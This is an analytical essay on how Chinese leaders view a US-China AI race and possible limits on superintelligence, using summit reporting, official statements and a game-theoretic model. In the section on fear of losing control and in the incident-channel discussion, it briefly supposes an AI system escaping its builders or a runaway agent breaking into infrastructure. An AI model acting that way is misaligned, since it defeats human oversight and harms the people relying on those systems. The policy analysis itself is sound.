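Bessent, Vance and Amodei have each described what a Chinese victory in AI would do to America, but Chinese leaders have said much less in public about what an American victory would do to China. So outsiders have to infer their attitude from speeches, how Chinese officials negotiate, and what Chinese companies build and buy.

Four attitudes seem possible. Each corresponds to different estimates in the trailing state's inequality and should lead to different behaviour.

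| Attitude | Estimates behind it | What Beijing would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that makes a halt attractive | Large *L*, and *c* well below *p* | Propose limits with inspections and press Washington to accept them |
| Fear that makes a halt look like a trap | Large *L*, and *c* close to *p* or above it | Refuse limits, and hurry or prepare to resist |
| Confidence in catching up | *p* not much above one half | Talk, but refuse any limit that fixes the present gap |
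| Disbelief in sudden dominance | Small *V* and *L* | Concentrate on using AI, and treat limits as a matter of trade and accidents |

Members of one government can hold different attitudes, and many acts fit more than one of them. For example, Beijing would give up nothing by saying that AI must stay under human control, whichever of the four attitudes it held.

### Putting AI to work across the economy

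China's official line is closest to disbelief in a decisive strategic advantage. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The government's "AI Plus" plan from that August aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese believe there is "no single race, but multiple races". In his account, Americans concentrate on AGI while China concentrates on putting AI into its factories, robots and connected devices.

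Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, agreed that Chinese officials are less "AGI-pilled" than Americans. He said they found American talk of extreme risks abstract and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China.

Some of China's conduct is consistent with doubt in Beijing that the first builder of superintelligence would dominate. A trailing government that expected such dominance would want its laboratories to buy every chip they could. Yet Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that in September 2026 the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and guessed that China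 was many years behind. Companies that could rent better chips in foreign data centres also had less need to buy the H200, so the lack of orders is only modest evidence of Beijing's view.

Beijing also courts other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg noted in September (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). A government that thought its best models might decide the contest would be more likely to keep them secret. But a follower loses less by giving its models away than the leader would, because the leader already has better ones.

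Many Americans doubt the official line. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that belief in AGI is so strong among people in his field that they wonder whether China has an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper found, however, that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the 2024 talks in Geneva, thinks China is behind because it lacks the means to compete, and that it presents this as indifference to AGI. The leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. They also have far less money. In May OpenAI's valuation was near $800 billion, while the leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion each.

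The contrast between spreading AI and racing to superintelligence is also less sharp than either side suggests. The first item in AI Plus covers automated research and engineering, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a blog of translated Chinese documents. A feedback loop would begin with applying AI to AI research, whether or not anyone in Beijing was aiming for superintelligence.

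### Geneva and the suspicion of a trap

When Xi met Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023, he and his foreign minister seemed serious about a channel between the two governments for AI emergencies, the Los Angeles Times reported. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who were there said the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. Sullivan said afterwards that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

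A halt could be a trap for China in two ways. The United States might sign it, continue in secret and dominate a China that had stopped, which is the danger that *c* measures. Or it might keep its word, and the agreement would fix China in second place, which *h* measures. The delegates in Geneva seem to have been more worried about the second, because they asked about chips. If they had feared secret American progress, they would probably have asked how anyone could inspect American laboratories.

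Chinese texts make the same complaint. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) puts equal emphasis on development and security. Its Chinese text claims that all countries, large or small, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes using an advantage in AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to firmly hold the initiative in AI governance"), an opinion piece on the news site Huanqiu, Zhang accused some Western states of imposing technology blockades and trying to use AI to contain others. None of these statements mentions the worry that the United States would agree to stop and then cheat.

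This matters for treaty design because inspections reduce *c* but do little about *h*. In the earlier example, with *c* = 30% and *L* = 1, the trailing state rejects a halt if coming second would leave it worse off by more than 0.6. Making American cheating impossible would raise that limit only to about 0.77. Chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits might do more than better monitoring of American data centres to win over a government that suspects containment, but Washington would be reluctant to offer either.

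Despite Chinese suspicion, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found little interest. Both sides could easily accept the limit because it did not affect the gap between them in AI. Neither government had to give up a system it wanted, and the agreement did not slow Chinese companies.

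The account of the Geneva talks comes largely from American officials, who had an interest in explaining why their initiative failed. Beijing also had some reason to be suspicious, since the Biden administration was tightening chip controls while asking it to discuss safety.

### Claude Mythos and the security chief

In spring 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model able to break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals, and kept it from general release. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. According to Remler, many Chinese technologists admired the model "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories said they might never catch up with the Americans.

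At the May summit Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety but signed nothing on AI. In July a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Beijing's most detailed statement of its fears came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published an article in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*.

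Press accounts differ on what Chen's article was about. The Los Angeles Times presented it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control. According to *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in the Business Times, Chen was mainly worried about "hostile forces" that might use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, and about foreign agencies collecting Chinese data. He also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology and "monopolise" industry standards. He did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, although Amodei had published his essay the day before.

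Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, supports Bloomberg's reading. It contrasts Chen's concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new cybersecurity threats, and wrote that AI had made attacks on China's critical infrastructure much cheaper and easier. He called for more Party control over AI and stricter government supervision, which he considered necessary to protect domestic stability, defend against such attacks and compete militarily with countries like the United States.

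Chen was therefore afraid of American AI, but not in the way Aschenbrenner's theory would predict. He described a stronger rival that hacks, spies, spreads propaganda and sets the rules, all of which present models can help with. Halting superintelligence would leave Mythos in American hands and remove none of these threats. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative". A country can lose the initiative and win it back, so this sounds like a long contest in which nobody gains permanent dominance.

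Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the article as a red line drawn before the talks with Washington. He told the newspaper that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry and would never trade its political security for an international safety agreement. If he is right, Beijing would find it very hard to accept the inspections that a halt needs, because inspectors would be examining systems that the Party considers essential to its survival.

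That week the foreign ministry also responded to the American debate about AI's dangers, which a researcher's public warning had set off. According to the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said the American approach would only disrupt global governance of AI. The accusation is consistent with Beijing not believing in sudden dominance, but a government that took the danger seriously might also say this to keep Americans from using that danger to justify limits on China.

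### Fear of losing control

A government can fear superintelligence without fearing the United States, because a system that escaped its builders could harm China whether they were American or Chinese. In the model, this fear accounts for most of a halt's appeal. Even if Beijing did not believe in a decisive advantage, like the doubting government in the earlier example (*V* = *L* = 0.1, *c* = 30%), it would accept a halt if it put the risk of losing control above about 0.6%. The threshold is so low because the example makes a catastrophe 90 times as bad as defeat.

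Chinese officials seem to take the danger more seriously than they did in Geneva. In a July 2026 speech, Xi named technological loss of control as a risk. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that the subject was appearing more often in official speeches and documents, and that China was watching incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face very closely. Chan also thought Beijing was becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind.

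The wording of Chinese texts leaves some doubt about how much this fear matters. Zhang's article lists biased algorithms, misuse of data, breaches of privacy, deepfakes, lost jobs and ethical lapses before loss of control. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025), by a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the aim as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "unchecked development". "Control" in such texts can mean preventing an AI system from acting on its own, preventing criminals and foreigners from misusing it, or keeping it under the Party's authority. The first is a reason for an international halt, but the other two are mostly reasons for domestic regulation, and China already reviews advanced models before release.

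Remler raises a related objection. He accepts that the Party would not like an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule, but thinks it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate about one, particularly when it sees itself as the weaker side. This is a fair point, but Chan sees the same weakness as a reason for Beijing to negotiate. In the model both can be right, since a trailing state gains from a halt that removes the prize and loses from one that only keeps it behind.

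### Does China expect to catch up?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the present gap makes cooperation difficult. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he said the United States still has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the trailing state's example with *c* = 30% and *L* = 1, Beijing would turn down a halt if it put its own chance of winning above 38%, and a government only a few months behind might well put it that high.

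The analyst Dan Wang gives a reason why being behind might not worry Beijing much. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his annual letter from December 2025, in which he says that China trails "but not by years" and that its laboratories could probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that who got the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War and much less in the Cold War. Wang's letter shows how a well-informed person could reject the belief in a decisive strategic advantage, but he was writing about San Francisco's ideas and does not claim to report Beijing's.

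The despair that Remler described among Chinese engineers suggests the opposite. Engineers and officials may disagree. The people training models know how few chips they have, while officials may look at the small gap between released models, or at the history of industries in which China started late and ended up ahead. But the Los Angeles Times pointed out that in earlier negotiations, such as those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization, Beijing stressed how far behind it was and won concessions as a result. Chinese complaints about falling behind could therefore be sincere, an argument for easier access to chips, or both.

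At least some people close to China's AI laboratories think that AI could upset the balance between states. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a draft policy paper by Tsinghua University and Alibaba Group, one of China's main AI developers, says that AI may change the balance of power between countries to an unusual degree, and that the United States leads in both the technology and its industrial use. The draft lists this change alongside many effects on the economy, culture and science, and does not suggest that it would be permanent.

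### The September summit

On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside their trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Only days earlier, Kennedy had said that such a meeting before the summit looked entirely unlikely. Roytburg called it the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's second term, as they had already held one in Geneva. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

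When the leaders met on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The White House then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

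The Americans named the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry went on calling the arrangement the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither side described it as a forum for limiting the development of superintelligence.

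The channel was equally modest. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count. If a runaway American agent got into Chinese infrastructure, a working channel could help Washington convince Beijing that the intrusion was not an attack. That would reduce the danger of war during a race without changing the race itself.

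McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The American side had also set limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The November round

Bessent set out the agenda for the next exchange on 10 November. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to preserve human control, and work on a direct channel for serious incidents. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working. On 16 November the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, partly closing the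 loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Euronews contrasted the two leaders in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China, the trailing state, was publicly asking for more cooperation than the United States. But communication and coordination are very far from a halt, and Xi gave up little by endorsing them while Trump was rejecting any regulation from abroad.

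In Shenzhen, Beijing probably wanted relief from chip export controls most of all. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. This resembles Geneva, where export controls displaced the subject the Americans had come to discuss, although by November both governments at least accepted that AI safety belonged on the agenda.

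Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If so, they had extended the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to armed forces in general. But no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which gives it a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

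On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because, he said, super intelligence "may be too super", though two months earlier he had called the dangers of AI a hoax. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is not clear whether the dialogue held the session due by November or the leaders' conversation took its place. Chan had said beforehand that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve such talks, and that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

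### What Chinese leaders may think in private

The public record fits confidence in catching up and disbelief in sudden dominance better than it fits either kind of fear. Chinese officials do see American limits as an attempt to contain China, which would make them wary of a halt even if they expected Washington to keep every promise. The evidence is weakest for the attitude that American advocates of a treaty most need, a fear of domination so strong that Beijing would press for a verified halt. No Chinese official proposes such a halt in these speeches, summaries and articles.

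Beijing's public statements are poor evidence of what it privately believes about a decisive advantage. If it feared American superintelligence, saying so would weaken its bargaining position and might encourage Washington to go faster. If it secretly hoped to win, it would gain by claiming to be interested only in using AI in factories and hospitals, because its diplomats could then blame the United States for the most dangerous work. In both cases it would sound like a government that truly did not believe in a decisive advantage.

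The evidence about Beijing's private views is limited and inconclusive. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflects private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. If so, and if Bloomberg's account of the article is the right one, that thinking is mainly about subversion, espionage and American control of technology. The Los Angeles Times also reports that American officials have found evidence of Chinese-linked groups trying to steal or replicate the best American models. Theft would help a government racing for superintelligence, but it would also help companies that only want a better product. In an April memo about industrial-scale copying, the White House did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it.

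Most of the people who interpret Beijing in these reports are also Americans, and several are former officials who negotiated with China or helped restrict its access to chips. Beijing's actions would be more informative than further statements. If it began pooling its scarce chips in one national project, or telling its laboratories to stop publishing their best models, that would suggest it had come to believe in a decisive advantage and meant to compete for it. An offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors in return for access to American ones would be the clearest sign that it wanted a halt.
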